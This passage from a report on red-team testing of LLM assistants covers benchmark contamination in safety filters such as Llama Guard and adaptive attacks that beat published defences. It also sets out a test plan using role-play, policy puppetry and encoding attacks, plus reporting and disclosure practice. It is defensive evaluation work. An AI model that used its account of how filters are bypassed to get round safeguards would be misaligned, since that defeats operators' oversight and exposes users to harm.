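| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

After this correction, Llama Guard 3's apparent fall of 26 percentage points largely disappears. It caught about a fifth of the harmful public prompts and roughly the same share of the new ones. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard still did much worse on the new prompts.

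The paper has some inconsistencies. Its list of sources includes 100 more harmless prompts than its total, so the estimates above use the totals, which match the published scores. The lowest public score in its main table is 51.1 per cent, not 54. One filter missing from that table scored 38.0 per cent overall, so it can't have scored more than about 42 per cent on the public prompts.

The models' familiarity with the prompts could explain part of the remaining fall. Most of the harmful public prompts had circulated since 2022 or 2023, so developers had plenty of time to train on them. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove developers did so.

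The new prompts were also harder. Many presented a harmful purpose as academic research or business. Difficulty can make a large difference to the error rate even among public prompts. The filters' combined error rate was between 9 and 28 per cent for the plain requests in one public collection, but 57 per cent for public jailbreaks collected from real users.

Some of the labels are debatable too. The published examples of new prompts include a customer's request for a late refund after a bereavement and a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Young's error rates suggest that a filter usually had to block prompts in these groups to be scored as correct. The labellers agreed closely with one another, but a refund request is outside what a filter for violence or weapons is designed to detect.

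Difficulty and labelling could explain much of the fall, so the study can't show how much of it was due to familiarity. A better test would use public and new requests, each in a plain and a disguised form, and have outsiders label them by the filter's own rules. If a filter did much worse on new plain requests than on public plain ones of similar difficulty, familiarity would be the most likely explanation.

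### Attackers who respond to the defence

Even a new set of prompts is fixed once the test begins. In adaptive testing, the attacker uses the defence's response to each prompt to improve the next one, which is closer to what a persistent user does.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, using automated methods and human attackers. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, usually using fixed prompts or weak automated attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the scoring.

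Four of the defences were separate filters. The automated attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three, including PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. But these tests used prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and the attacker saw the filter's confidence score after each try. Someone using a public assistant would normally see only the reply, so they may succeed much less often.

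On selected tasks, the human attackers as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. More than 500 people took part in the whole competition, so the group's result doesn't show how likely one person is to succeed.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not what resources that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. A fixed set of prompts is a good way for an operator to find known weaknesses and compare versions, but a low attack success rate on those prompts is little evidence of how well the assistant would withstand an attacker who adapts.

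An adaptive test needs a stated budget, such as 20 hours or 500 attempts per tester, so that readers can compare its results with those of other tests. Results also depend on what the testers know. Testers who have a description of the filters can find weaknesses faster, while testers with ordinary access better show what a member of the public could do.

### A test plan for one assistant

Consider an assistant that answers questions about benefits in English, Welsh and Polish, with one input filter and one output filter. Its operator wants to know how well it resists role-play, policy puppetry and encoding attacks, and needs undisguised requests as a baseline. That makes four kinds of prompt. Suppose there are also five subjects, such as benefit fraud and other people's personal data, and that the operator wants to test:

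- three languages;
- single messages and longer conversations;
- retrieval on and off;
- each of the two filters on and off;
- harmful requests and matched harmless ones.

The number of combinations is

4 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,920

With 50 prompts for each combination, the operator would need 96,000 tests. Most of these would add little.

The easiest way to reduce the number of test runs is to let the filters record their verdicts without blocking anything, on a private copy of the assistant. For single messages, one run then shows what would have happened with either filter, both or neither. It also gives the pass rate, and running the input filter again with the retrieved passages gives the flip rate. In longer conversations, the filters have to block normally, because a blocked message would change what the attacker wrote next.

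The operator can then test every subject in the most common setting, a single English message with retrieval on, and a mix of subjects in the other settings.

| Part of the test | Combinations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages in English, retrieval on | 4 kinds of prompt × 5 subjects × harmful or harmless | 40 |
| Welsh and Polish | 4 kinds of prompt × 2 languages × harmful or harmless | 16 |
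| Longer conversations in English | 4 kinds of prompt × harmful or harmless | 8 |
| Single messages in English, retrieval off | 4 kinds of prompt × harmful or harmless | 8 |
| **Total** | | **72** |

At 50 prompts each, this comes to 3,600 tests, half of which use harmful requests. If reading an answer takes a minute, people could review all 1,800 of those answers in about 30 hours, plus extra time for the longer conversations. The operator would then not need a model judge.

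The harmless prompts should have the same disguises as the harmful ones. For example, the operator could pair a role-play prompt about cheating on a claim with one in which the same character asks when payments arrive. The operator should also count cases in which a filter returns no valid verdict. In Young's tests, two filters answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6 and 11.1 per cent of their responses.

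Fifty tests per combination are too few to rule out a low success rate, but the operator can combine related results. The first part of the plan includes 250 harmful role-play prompts across the five subjects. If they are reasonably varied and none succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate for that mixture is about 1.2 per cent. The assistant could still be much weaker on one subject than on the others, so any success should lead to more tests on that subject.

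The smaller plan also misses weaknesses that appear only in particular combinations, such as encoded Polish in a long conversation. Part of the budget should therefore go to adaptive testers, who can start from the attacks that came closest to working. The operator should also repeat some prompts ten times each, and withhold some from the people who tune the filters so that the next test includes prompts the filters haven't been tuned to.

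### What a test report should disclose

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that measure different things or measure them badly. A published rate is of little use for comparison without a description of how the testers obtained it.

A useful result for the benefits assistant might read as follows. In November 2026, with both filters and retrieval on, the assistant gave usable help with a forbidden request in 6 of 250 role-play tests. Each test was a single English message, tried once. Two people read every answer and agreed on 244. The same requests succeeded twice without role-play. The filters blocked 9 of 250 harmless prompts with matching role-play.

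Readers would also need the versions of the model and filters, their settings and thresholds, the assistant's system prompt or a description of it, and the date of the document collection. The report should explain where the prompts came from, which ones the testers discarded and what the attackers knew. If a model judged the answers, the report should give that model's version, its instructions and its error rates on answers labelled by people. Those labelled answers should include a sample that the judge rated harmless, because otherwise the error rates will leave out successful attacks that the judge missed.

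The baseline must have the same number of tries as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if an attack gets five answers per request, testers should also send the plain request five times. Otherwise, some of the disguise's apparent benefit may come from the extra tries. An operator can publish all this but share the prompts that worked only with people who need them to reproduce or fix the problem.

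### Reporting and retesting weaknesses

Someone who finds a jailbreak needs to know where to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent gave no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about.

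*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project of the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explores how methods from ordinary software security could apply to AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the two agencies have suggested principles for programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around safeguards, with or without a reward. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies consider the reward programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic a potentially useful way to keep safeguards effective after release.

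It is harder to decide who is responsible when an assistant combines products from several companies. The operator controls the standing instructions and the document collection, but may rent the model from one company and a filter from another. It makes sense for the operator to receive all reports and pass each one to whoever can fix the cause. A report should include the full conversation, the date, the retrieved passages if the finder can see them, and how many times the attack worked out of how many tries. The finder should send the report privately and allow time for a fix before publishing.

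The operator then has to test the fix, and a few failed attacks are not enough to show that it works. If an attack originally worked 5 per cent of the time, ten attempts would all fail about 60 per cent of the time even without the fix. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Repeating the original prompt can also give false reassurance, since the filter may now block only that prompt. Someone who hasn't seen how the fix works should write new versions of the attack, and the operator should rerun the matched harmless prompts to check that the filter hasn't started blocking ordinary questions. The operator can then add the original attack to the fixed set of tests run whenever the model, the filters or the document collection changes.
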